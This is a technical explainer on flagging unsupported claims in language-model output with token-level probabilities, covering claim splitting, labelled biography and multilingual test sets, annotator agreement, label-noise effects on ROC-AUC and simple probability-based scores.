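# Detecting Unsupported Claims in Language Model Output with Token-Level Confidence Scores

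## What it means to flag claims by token probability

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes how probable every possible next token is. Researchers use these probabilities to look for factual errors. If the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote, or split its probability between two different dates or prices, the statement is a candidate for checking. Looking everything up in an outside source can also catch hallucinations, the usual term for fluent statements with no basis in fact, but that takes time and the source may have gaps. Using the probabilities adds little time because the model has already computed them. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set with a label on each statement, the simplest probability score took 8 seconds to compute for answers that took 2,758 seconds to generate.

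Early tools scored whole answers. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a Python library with a demo chat page, showed a confidence score beside each reply. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) scored individual claims instead. A claim is a short statement from a model's output that a reader can judge true or false on its own. An unsupported claim is one that the reference source or the human annotator does not confirm.

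### Tokens and next-token probabilities

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution.

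*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing a price in dollars. After "1,", both "699" and "499" have a high probability as the next token. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vocabulary held only these two tokens and "299", with logits of 3, 2.5 and 0. The softmax would give them probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. If the first logit were 8 instead of 3, "699" would get more than 99%. People in the field say that the model "hesitates" in the first case but not in the second. The word is useful as long as it means only that the probability is spread over several tokens.

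A decoding rule then picks one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces "699" every time. Sampled decoding draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "499" in about 37 runs out of 100. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below one shifts probability toward the most probable tokens. At 0.5, the 60% in the example becomes 73%. Anyone comparing scores from two systems should therefore check which decoding rule each used and whether the recorded probabilities come from before or after the temperature step.

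The chosen token joins the text and the model computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, write as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $y_{<l}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The condition on $y_{<l}$ matters more than it may seem to. Each probability takes the earlier text as given, mistakes included, and Vashurin and colleagues warn that a wrong claim near the start can lead to further wrong claims later. Those later claims may look quite probable, given the first mistake.

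### Who can read the probabilities

White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or internal states, while black-box methods need only the text. Every method that scores claims from token probabilities is white-box, so it can be used only where those probabilities are available.

Token probabilities are easy to get from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can even be computed long after the model wrote the text. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) had annotated answers without stored probabilities, so they ran each answer back through the model that had written it and recorded each token's probability.

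Access to token probabilities can be more limited with commercial models. When Fadeeva and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now tells developers to remove the log-probability fields from a request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so outside users cannot apply these methods to them. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but using it turns reasoning off.

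### Why score claims and not answers

In the example from Dentan and colleagues, the answer that includes the price contains nine claims, and only the price is wrong. A reader cannot tell from a single score for the whole answer, however accurate, which claim to distrust.

Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of famous people and checked the claims with FactScore, an automatic tool that compares them with Wikipedia. For GPT-3.5-turbo, FactScore confirmed 89.4% of 3,875 claims, so roughly one in ten was unsupported. If each claim had a one in ten chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer of twenty claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 88% of the time. A warning on the whole answer would then nearly always be right, but it would tell the reader very little.

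Real errors tend to occur in the same answers, so the true figure is probably lower. In *MUCH*, 60.4% of answers contain at least one non-factual claim, and in those answers an average of 49.8% of the claims are non-factual. Even with this clustering, rejecting every answer that contains a non-factual claim would discard about as many factual claims as non-factual ones.

Length causes a further problem, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong, so a label on the whole answer partly measures its length. On tasks where Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, worked from supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues found an unsupported passage in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. According to *IUQ* (2026), a method for long answers, approaches that use token probabilities also become less effective as the generated text grows.

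### From an answer to highlighted claims

The procedure of Fadeeva and colleagues has become the usual one. In their example, a model generates a biography of the singer Madonna, and a second model splits the text into claims, such as "Madonna was born on August 16, 1958", "Madonna was born in Bay City, Michigan" and "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards".

Next, the system matches each claim to the tokens it came from, because the splitting model rewrites the sentences, while the probabilities belong to the original tokens. For Vicuna 13b, an open model, about 5% of the claims had no clean match, and the researchers left them out.

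The system then computes a number for each token and combines the numbers into an uncertainty score for the claim. A higher score is meant to indicate that the claim is more likely to be unsupported. Most of the research is about which of the many ways to compute this score to choose. Finally, the system highlights the claims that score above a threshold, which the researchers set on separate validation data. A token can belong to two claims, as "born" does in the Madonna text. If only one of the two claims scores above the threshold, the system doesn't highlight the token.

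In this case the number of Grammys was wrong. The system highlighted this error when it used claim-conditioned probability, the researchers' own score, but highlighted a different, correct claim when it used the plain probability of a claim's tokens.

### Counting the hits and the false alarms

To judge a flagging system one needs claims whose labels are known. The unsupported claim is the positive case, since it is the thing the system is looking for. Take an invented test of 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported:

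| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Supported | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of unsupported claims that the system flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of supported claims that it flagged, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

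Three out of five highlights in this test are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. This happens because the base rate, the share of all claims that are unsupported, is also 10%. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nine to one, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the system would flag 300 unsupported claims and 50 supported ones, and precision would rise to 86%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because a system that never flagged anything would get 900 claims right, while the system in the table gets 870.

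Published figures differ in which class the researchers call positive and in what unit they count, so both are worth checking. Fadeeva and colleagues treat unsupported claims as positive in their main results, but a table of examples in their appendix treats them as negative, so a false claim correctly labelled false appears there as a "true negative". *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formulas for precision and recall to single tokens, which gives a long wrong passage more weight than a short wrong date.

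### The assumption underneath, and two ways it fails

Flagging claims by token probability assumes that a model is more likely to get a fact wrong when it is uncertain about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a decent reason to believe this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing when they are uncertain, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a blank. If many errors are guesses, the probability should often be split among several candidates, such as different prices or years.

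The evidence is mixed on how often low token probability marks an unsupported claim. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They scored whole responses, so their results are only indirect evidence about individual claims. The scores gave a useful signal on some tasks and a weak one on others, and none was reliable on all four.

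Flagging claims by low token probability can miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training data. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) showed that models also make high-certainty errors on questions they are able to answer, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) measured how common these errors are.

In the HACK experiment, researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They kept the questions that a model got right all six times, then asked them again with an ordinary change to the prompt, such as an instruction to be clear and accurate. The models now got between about 4% and 11% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and the question set. They made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty.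 The range is wide because it covers base and instruction-tuned versions of the models, two question sets and three measures of certainty. The researchers used a fairly strict cut-off for "high", so these figures do not overstate the problem.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to raise the probability it assigns to its errors. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. A threshold that caught such errors would also flag many correct answers. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for today's leading systems. But the results don't suggest that the problem goes away with size, since that model assigned, if anything, slightly higher probabilities to its errors than the 9-billion-parameter version did.

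The opposite failure can occur when a model hesitates only over wording. After "1,699 with", the model in the example from Dentan and colleagues may waver between "an" and "the", and neither choice makes the answer less true. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish this kind of hesitation from two others. A model may be unsure what to mention next, such as a person's year of graduation or their field of study; how to phrase it, such as "art" or "painting"; or which fact is correct, with "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" all probable. Only the last has much to do with error, but all three lower the probability of the written token in the same way, so a low score based only on that probability could result from any of them.

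In the table, confident errors are false negatives and lower recall, while hesitation over wording adds false positives and lowers precision. The second problem looks easier to fix, because the distribution still contains the alternatives and one can examine what they mean. With a confident error, there may be no alternative with substantial probability to examine.

### Factual error and conflict with a document

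"Hallucination" covers two kinds of error, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error departs from known facts about the world, while a faithfulness error departs from the model's input, such as a document to summarise or instructions to follow.

A claim can be true and still contradict the supplied text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text which states that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers "1998" is factually correct but has not followed the text. RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers that Agnimo and colleagues used, counts such an answer as a hallucination. Authors define "hallucination" differently, however, and *HalluLens* (2025), another test set, separates it from factuality altogether.

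The subject here is factual error. A reference source, often Wikipedia, stands in for the facts, and the model does not see it while writing. A true claim can count as unsupported if the source does not mention it. Results for one fault may not hold for the other. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, most kinds of score were reasonably good at identifying wrong answers to short factual questions, but the same kinds did little better than chance on RAGTruth.

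## Building a test set of labelled claims

To test an uncertainty score on factual errors, researchers need text with known token probabilities, a way to split the text into claims, and a label for each claim. They usually use biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose biographies for *FActScore* because they consist mostly of specific, objective facts, their subjects range from world-famous to obscure, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well with few contradictions.

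### Letting the model write

Fadeeva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the most famous people since 1900 and had each English-language model write 100 biographies. The prompt was a single line, such as "Give me a biography for [name]". They limited output to 256 tokens and cut off any unfinished last sentence. They got the names for Chinese and Russian from ChatGPT, and those for Arabic from the most visited pages of Arabic Wikipedia. Vashurin and colleagues used the same task, also with 100 people, in their benchmark built on LM-Polygraph.

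| Study | Model and language | Claims | Unsupported | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Mistral 7b, English | 3,824 | 28.9% | FActScore |
| | Vicuna 13b, English | 3,617 | 21.8% | FActScore |
| | Jais 13b, English | 1,407 | 15.7% | FActScore |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 3,875 | 10.6% | FActScore |
| | Vicuna 13b, English | 100 | 29.9% | people |
| | Yi 6b, Chinese | 1,603 | 6.0% | people |
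| | Jais 13b, Arabic | 186 | 27.0% | people |
| | GPT-4, Arabic | 200 | 7.5% | people |
| | Vikhr 7b, Russian | 146 | 27.4% | people |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Mistral 7b, English | 2,499 | 20.5% | GPT-4 |
| | Jais 13b, English | 1,100 | 16.7% | GPT-4 |
| | Jais 13b, Arabic | 1,031 | 17.4% | GPT-4 |
| | Vikhr 7b, Russian | 3,104 | 58.6% | GPT-4 |
| | Yi 6b, Chinese | 2,703 | 20.0% | GPT-4 |

Base rates differ even for the same model, as with Yi and Vikhr, so they depend on more than the model. The choice of people has a large effect. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's facts about the best-known people in their sample and 16% of its facts about the rarest. A list of famous people therefore yields few errors to detect. Every result for GPT-4's Arabic biographies depends on just 15 unsupported claims.

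*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) got round the shortage by choosing subjects for which Google returned few results, since ChatGPT rarely made mistakes about common ones. Today's models presumably make fewer mistakes about famous people than the models in the table did, so a new test set would need rarer subjects or many more claims. But rare subjects often have short Wikipedia pages, so more true claims about them will count as unsupported.

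Length also affects the base rate. Min and colleagues found significantly more errors in the later parts of a biography, probably because models tend to start with well-known facts such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Capping the output at 256 tokens would therefore lower the base rate a little.

Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, selected for errors directly. Their test set, Mu-SHROOM, covers 14 languages and 38 models. The organisers read Wikipedia pages and wrote one question per page with a definite answer, such as a number, a place or a name. They generated several answers to each question under different settings, then picked one by hand that was fluent, relevant and seemed to contain a hallucination or something else worth annotating. This method collects errors efficiently, but the error rate in the test set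 does not indicate how often the models are wrong. The set probably also over-represents errors that a reader notices at a glance.

*MUCH* reused the Mu-SHROOM questions but generated new answers. It took about 200 questions in each of four languages (English, French, Spanish and German) and had four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answer each one at two temperatures. This produced 6,448 answers, all kept at this stage. The prompt asked for very concise answers, and they average only 24.5 tokens, so the dataset tests confidence scores on short factual replies rather than long biographies.

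### Scoring text that another model wrote

When each model writes its own text, annotators have to label each model's output separately. An older design avoids this by reusing one set of labelled passages. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences once. The researchers collected GPT-3's own token probabilities, which OpenAI still provided at the time. They also ran the finished passages through LLaMA, an open model, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. A model used to score another model's text in this way is called a proxy.

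Fadeeva and colleagues object that a proxy model would often have written something else, so its probabilities are not very informative about the text it scores. For example, if GPT-3 gives a birthplace where LLaMA would have given a profession, LLaMA assigns the birthplace a low probability even if neither model is uncertain about the fact. And if GPT-3's probability was split between two towns, LLaMA's distribution may not reflect that. Consistent with this objection, Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA's probabilities identified non-factual sentences noticeably less well than GPT-3's own.

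Researchers still score text with models that did not write it. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) scored ChatGPT biographies with 17 other models. Its results are best read as a test of proxy scoring. They are useful to someone who buys text from a closed model and can only run an open one beside it, but they are a poor guide to how well a model's own probabilities work.

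Running an answer back through the same model that wrote it, as Agnimo and colleagues did, recovers the original probabilities, but storing them when the answer is generated is better. *MUCH* includes the 24 highest logits at every position, so other researchers can try a new white-box score on the same answers and labels without generating anything. However, they cannot add a new model this way or test a score that needs the model's attention weights.

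### Splitting the text and finding the tokens

Min and colleagues split text into "atomic facts", claims that each convey a single piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse to label because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. They used InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, to draft the split, and human annotators corrected it. A model's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that the reference source supports.

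This measure rests on three assumptions: that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, keeps all three. The equal weighting carries over to claim-level tests of uncertainty scores, where missing a wrong cause of death counts as much as missing a wrong middle name.

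To match each claim to its tokens, Fadeeva and colleagues gave a model the claim and the original sentence and asked it to list, in order, the words in the sentence that the claim follows from. They then looked up the tokens for those words. The match fails when the model outputs a refusal or a word that isn't in the sentence. Dropping the 5% of Vicuna claims that had no match has little effect on the base rate of unsupported claims, which would rise only from 21.8% to about 26% even if all the dropped claims were unsupported. The loss matters more in a live system, where one claim in twenty would get no score.

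*MUCH* replaces the splitting model with a few rules. Its program goes through the answer word by word and starts a new piece at every punctuation mark or stopword (a common function word such as "the", "was" or "in"). If several of these come in a row, they start only one piece. The program then assigns each token to a piece, so every claim has tokens, and the same text always produces the same split. Splitting the whole set took 6 seconds, or 0.2% of the generation time. Rewriting every claim with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing the answer did.

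However, the pieces are often not claims in the usual sense. The rules would split "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" into "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis", and nobody can judge "was Clovis" without the rest of the sentence. The annotators of *MUCH* therefore saw the question and the full answer, and they labelled the piece containing the wrong name as incorrect. Scores that compare meanings also need context, so the researchers had to supply the eight tokens before and after each token to run claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on these pieces.

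### How the unit changes the base rate

Researchers also label whole sentences, single entities, or spans of characters. The choice changes the base rate even when the text and the errors stay the same. Yeh and colleagues give the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", which has the right date but the wrong place. The table shows five ways to count this sentence. The splits into entities and into the pieces used in *MUCH* are approximate.

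| Unit | Number in the sentence | Wrong | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Claim | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Piece, as in *MUCH* | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Character | 45 | 11 | 24% |
| Entity, with neutral words included | 6 | 1 | 17% |

In real data, the error rate depends on which unit is labelled. Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity from 157 ChatGPT biographies that came with FActScore labels. These seem to be the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, since ChatGPT answered 85.8% of their 183 prompts, which makes 157. Annotators found about 35% of the relevant atomic facts unsupported. GPT-4o then transferred the labels to 18,785 entities, with people checking the result, and only 15% of the entities counted as wrong. The entities include neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct. A score can therefore do well partly by giving low uncertainty to prepositions,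 which is no use to a reader.

Manakul and colleagues labelled 73% of their GPT-3 sentences non-factual, partly because one wrong detail was enough for that label and partly because GPT-3 was a weaker model than its successors. Any report of precision therefore needs to state which unit of text was labelled.

### Labels from people

Annotators find this work hard, even with Wikipedia open. Min and colleagues paid freelancers to mark each atomic fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote them.

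The label "not supported" covers more than false claims. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts with this label from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In seven, Wikipedia did not mention something that the annotators would have expected to find there, such as a film role. Five facts were subjective, and three labels were mistakes. PerplexityAI copies from web pages, so these proportions will differ for a model that writes without searching.

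Plain agreement rates can flatter the annotators. If 90% of claims are supported, two people who each marked a random 10% as unsupported would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Manakul and colleagues report a kappa of 0.748 for labelling sentences as factual or non-factual, and 0.595 when annotators also had to separate minor from major inaccuracies.

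For Mu-SHROOM, annotators marked the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct. Vázquez and colleagues measured agreement by taking every character that at least one annotator had marked and averaging the share of annotators who had marked it. On the test data, agreement ranged from 0.49 for English to 0.87 for Italian. Three annotators who never marked the same character would score 0.33, so the English score is low. English had more annotators, which automatically lowers the score, but the organisers found that this did not explain all of the disagreement.

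How researchers resolve disagreements between annotators also affects the base rate. Mu-SHROOM uses the majority label. Fadeeva and colleagues called a claim supported only if both annotators did, and Manakul and colleagues likewise kept the worse of two labels. This strictness makes sense if the aim is to catch every error, but it accumulates the annotators' mistakes. If each of two annotators independently rejects 5% of the true claims by mistake, nearly 10% of the true claims will be labelled unsupported.

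### Labels from FActScore

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every new model, so most test sets use automatic ones. The automatic version of FActScore retrieves Wikipedia passages about the subject of a biography and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, measured as the difference between the estimated and true share of supported facts over a whole set of biographies. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in that share, so the percentage of individual claims with wrong labels can be higher than 2%.

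On the 100 Vicuna claims that people had also labelled, Fadeeva and colleagues found that FActScore was right 77.2% of the time. That is a weak result, since people had marked 70.1% of the claims as supported, and a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 70.1% of the time. They also report a ROC-AUC of 0.72 for FActScore. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random unsupported claim gets a higher score than a random supported one, with ties counting as half. For a tool that only answers yes or no, it equals the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate. The reported accuracy and ROC-AUC therefore imply that FActScore caught about 59% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 15% of the supported ones. They also imply a kappa of roughly 0.45 against the human labels.

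Min and colleagues had noticed that when ChatGPT checks facts, as it did here, it errs mostly by accepting unsupported ones. This may be one reason the unsupported share for Vicuna is lower by FActScore (21.8%) than by hand (29.9%). The strict rule for combining the two annotators' labels may be another.

Some of the disagreements between FActScore and the annotators are not clearly FActScore's errors. It accepted "Sagan was a prolific writer" and "Hawking showed an early aptitude for science", and the annotators rejected both. Claims like these violate the assumption that whether a claim is supported is beyond dispute. Other disagreements were clearly FActScore's errors, such as its rejection of the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute.

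### Labels from GPT-4 and its successors

Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step about each claim and then label it supported, unsupported or unknown. They discarded the unknown claims, which never made up more than 8% of a set. Three people labelled a subset in each language, and the team compared GPT-4's labels with theirs. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with unsupported claims as the positive class.

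| Subset | Claims | Accuracy | F1 | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7b | 97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 16.5% |
| Arabic, Jais 13b | 132 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 28.3% |
| Russian, Vikhr 7b | 275 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 15.6% |
| Chinese, Yi | 100 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 35.0% |

The English labels look much better than FActScore's, although both comparisons use only about 100 claims. The annotators also agreed well with each other, with a three-rater kappa of 0.85 to 0.90.

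*MUCH* used two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to label every piece of each answer as correct or incorrect. Each model received the Wikipedia page's summary box and the three passages from the page that best matched the question. The labelling cost about $50. People working at 350 claims an hour would have needed about 100 hours.

Annotators had to label unverifiable statements as incorrect, along with true details about the wrong person. A refusal such as "I did not find any information" counted as correct because it asserts nothing false. A population figure that was off by less than 10% counted as correct only if it had "around" in front of it. An early version of the instructions included a neutral label, but the researchers dropped it because it caused most of the disagreement between annotators.

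They then kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it. This left 4,873 of the 6,448 answers (75.6%) and 20,751 of the 34,145 claims (60.8%). The kappa values show what the filter did:

| Comparison | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.753 | 1, by construction |
| Two human annotators | 0.797 | 0.922 |
| GPT labels and each annotator | not reported | 0.821 and 0.848 |

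The remaining labels are good, though people still agree with each other more than with the GPT models. The filter can't remove a mistake that both models make, and they probably make some of the same mistakes because they come from the same company and read the same three passages.

A larger concern is that the filter must have removed claims that were harder to judge, since people agree far more often on the remaining ones. The removed claims are probably also harder for uncertainty scores, though the published results do not test this. If so, areas under the curve measured on *MUCH* are somewhat higher than they would be on ordinary output.

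The rule also discards long answers more often. If the two models disagreed on 3% of claims at random, an answer with four claims would be kept 89% of the time and one with twenty claims 54% of the time. Calculated from the paper's totals, the answers discarded as ambiguous had about 8.5 claims each, twice the average of 4.26 in the final set. The paper gives 5.30 for the ambiguous answers, but that is the average over all 6,448 answers. The two models probably agreed on most of the lost claims, which were discarded because of another claim in the same answer.

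The filter kept about 84% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, against 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma, which made the most errors of the four models, therefore accounts for a larger share of the final set than of the answers originally generated.

### What wrong labels do to the measured ROC-AUC

Any of these sets will contain some wrong labels. Their effect on ROC-AUC is easy to calculate if mislabelled claims have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as correctly labelled ones, both among truly supported claims and among truly unsupported claims.

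Let $A$ be the true ROC-AUC. Let $a$ be the share of correct labels among the claims marked unsupported, and $b$ the share of correct labels among those marked supported. Now draw one claim from each group:

- Both labels are right with probability $ab$. The claim marked unsupported then gets the higher score with probability $A$.
- Exactly one label is wrong with probability $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$. Both claims then belong to the same true class, so the probability is one half.
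- Both labels are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The classes have changed places, and the probability is $1-A$.

Adding these up gives the ROC-AUC that a researcher would observe:

$$A_{\text{obs}} = abA + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] + (1-a)(1-b)(1-A)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms leaves

$$A_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

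Mistakes of this kind pull every method's ROC-AUC toward 0.5 by the same factor. The order of the methods stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, so real differences are harder to detect. For the Arabic subset of Vashurin and colleagues, the published accuracy, F1 and base rate imply that $a$ is about 0.83 and $b$ about 0.92, which gives a factor of 0.75. A true ROC-AUC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.72 or 0.73. For the English subset the factor is about 0.98, so the loss is negligible. A method can therefore look worse in Arabic than in English only because the Arabic labels are less accurate.

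The formula can be tested on the Vicuna claims, because Fadeeva and colleagues report ROC-AUC with both human and FActScore labels. From the error rates worked out above, $a$ is about 0.63 and $b$ about 0.83, so the factor is 0.45. If the human labels are correct and FActScore's mistakes are independent of the score, switching from human to FActScore labels should have lowered CCP's ROC-AUC from 0.78 to about 0.63, but it was 0.74. The other four scores should have dropped from between 0.65 and 0.69 to between 0.57 and 0.59, but they were 0.64 or 0.65.

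With about 30 unsupported claims, each of these figures could be off by several points by chance. Still, all five scores held up much better than the formula predicts, and the most likely explanation is that FActScore's mistakes are not independent of the scores. The paper's five examples of claims on which FActScore and the annotators disagreed fit this explanation. CCP uncertainty was high for the two claims that FActScore wrongly rejected (1.0 and 0.716) and low for the three that it wrongly accepted (0.001, 0.141 and 0.185), so CCP counts as correct on all five when FActScore's labels are used. These examples are only weak evidence, because the researchers chose them. The researchers present CCP's agreement with FActScore as a strength, since CCP doesn't consult any source, but the agreement also means that FActScore's labels make CCP look better than labels with equally frequent random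 mistakes would.

Labelling mistakes are likely to be correlated with the confidence score. Models often assign high uncertainty to little-known facts, which Wikipedia also tends to leave out, so true but obscure claims get both high uncertainty and the label "unsupported". The model under test can also assign high probability to a widespread falsehood that a labelling model trained on similar text labels "supported". In both cases the mistake agrees with the score and raises the measured ROC-AUC, possibly above the true value. Other mistakes can lower it, for instance when the model assigns high confidence to a true claim that the retrieved passages omit.

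Unlike independent labelling mistakes, dependent ones can also change how the methods rank. P(True) asks a model whether its own claim is true, so it resembles automatic labelling more closely than a plain token probability does. If the labelling model and the tested model share misconceptions, P(True) may get an inflated score. A few hundred human labels on the same claims are enough to check for this, if the researcher uses them to recompute every method's area under the curve and not only to measure the accuracy of the automatic labels.

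### The Russian claims

One discrepancy in the biography sets is too large for any of these explanations to account for. Vashurin and colleagues report that GPT-4 marked 58.6% of the 3,104 Russian claims as unsupported, but the share is 15.6% in the subset of 275 claims that people checked. The paper describes this subset as random, but a random sample should have contained about 161 unsupported claims, and the difference between that and the actual 43 is too large to be due to chance.

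Mislabelling does not explain the difference either. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 89% of the subset, so it labelled at most about 27% of those claims unsupported (the annotators' 15.6% plus the 11% on which they disagreed), compared with 59% of the whole set.

The figures for the subset are inconsistent. With 43 unsupported claims and about 30 wrong labels, F1 could be at most 0.74, even if GPT-4 had found all 43, but the reported F1 is 0.80. Similarly, F1 in the Chinese row could be at most 0.86 but is reported as 0.89. Perhaps F1 in these rows is an average over both classes, or the shares are misprints. If the Russian accuracy and F1 are both right, between 20% and 35% of the subset must be unsupported. That range includes the 27.4% that Fadeeva and colleagues found by hand for the same model, but is far below 58.6%.

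The paper does not comment on the gap. The subset may come from a different run or a different list of people, or GPT-4 may have handled most of the Russian claims in a way the subset doesn't show. It would be safer to leave the Russian results out of any average across languages until someone labels a fresh sample of the 3,104 claims by hand.

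## Scores computed from token probabilities alone

Once the claims have labels, each one needs an uncertainty score. The scores in this table are based only on token probabilities, not on what the words mean. This approach takes little computation but causes many of the scores' mistakes.

| Score | What it needs for each token | Extra run of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | Probability of the written token | No |
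| Perplexity | Probability of the written token | No |
| Token entropy | The whole distribution, or its top entries | No |
| PMI | Probability of the written token, with and without the prompt | Yes |

The first three scores take almost no time to compute. In *MUCH*, entropy took less than a second longer than the simplest probability score, and both took about 0.3% of the generation time. Dentan and colleagues measured a higher share, about 2.7%, which few users would notice.

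### Claim probability

The most direct score multiplies the probabilities of a claim's tokens and subtracts the product from one:

$$U_{\text{MSP}}(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Here $C$ is the set of positions of the claim's tokens in the answer. Each probability still depends on the prompt $x$ and all earlier text, including words outside the claim.

The product is the probability of a particular wording, which is only loosely related to how likely the claim is to be true. Harmless uncertainty about phrasing or about what to mention next lowers it too. Fadeeva and colleagues found many more false positives with claim probability than with CCP, which tries to ignore both kinds of uncertainty. The product can also be low because many different answers would be right. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to pick a month and day uniformly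 at random. Its answers were all valid, yet their average probability was below 3%. When asked for a coin flip, however, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" every time, with a probability close to 1.

Two claims can share a token, as with "born" in the Madonna biography, so a single low probability can raise both claims' scores and cause two false alarms.

Anyone computing this score should store the sum of the log probabilities as well as the product. In single-precision arithmetic, one minus any number below about 0.00000003 rounds to exactly 1, and the product for just eight tokens with a probability of 0.1 is 0.00000001. The least probable claims therefore all get the same score, but they can still be ranked by the sum of their log probabilities.

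### What "MSP" stands for

In classification, MSP stands for "maximum softmax probability", the probability of the top class. The equivalent for text is the probability of the top token at each step, whether or not the model wrote that token. Vashurin and colleagues instead use MSP for "maximum sequence probability", the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Fadeeva and colleagues compute the same product and call it "Maximum Probability". *MUCH* includes the top token's probability as "Maximum Likelihood" and the written token's probability as "Token Likelihood".

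With greedy decoding, the written token's probability and the top token's probability are identical, because the model always writes the top token. With sampling, they can differ widely. If the model in the earlier price example samples "299", the written token's probability is 0.03 and the top token's is 0.60. The top token's probability stays at 0.60 whichever price the model writes, so it cannot distinguish a likely price from an unlikely one. The written token's probability can, but it also drops when sampling produces an unusual word that is accurate.

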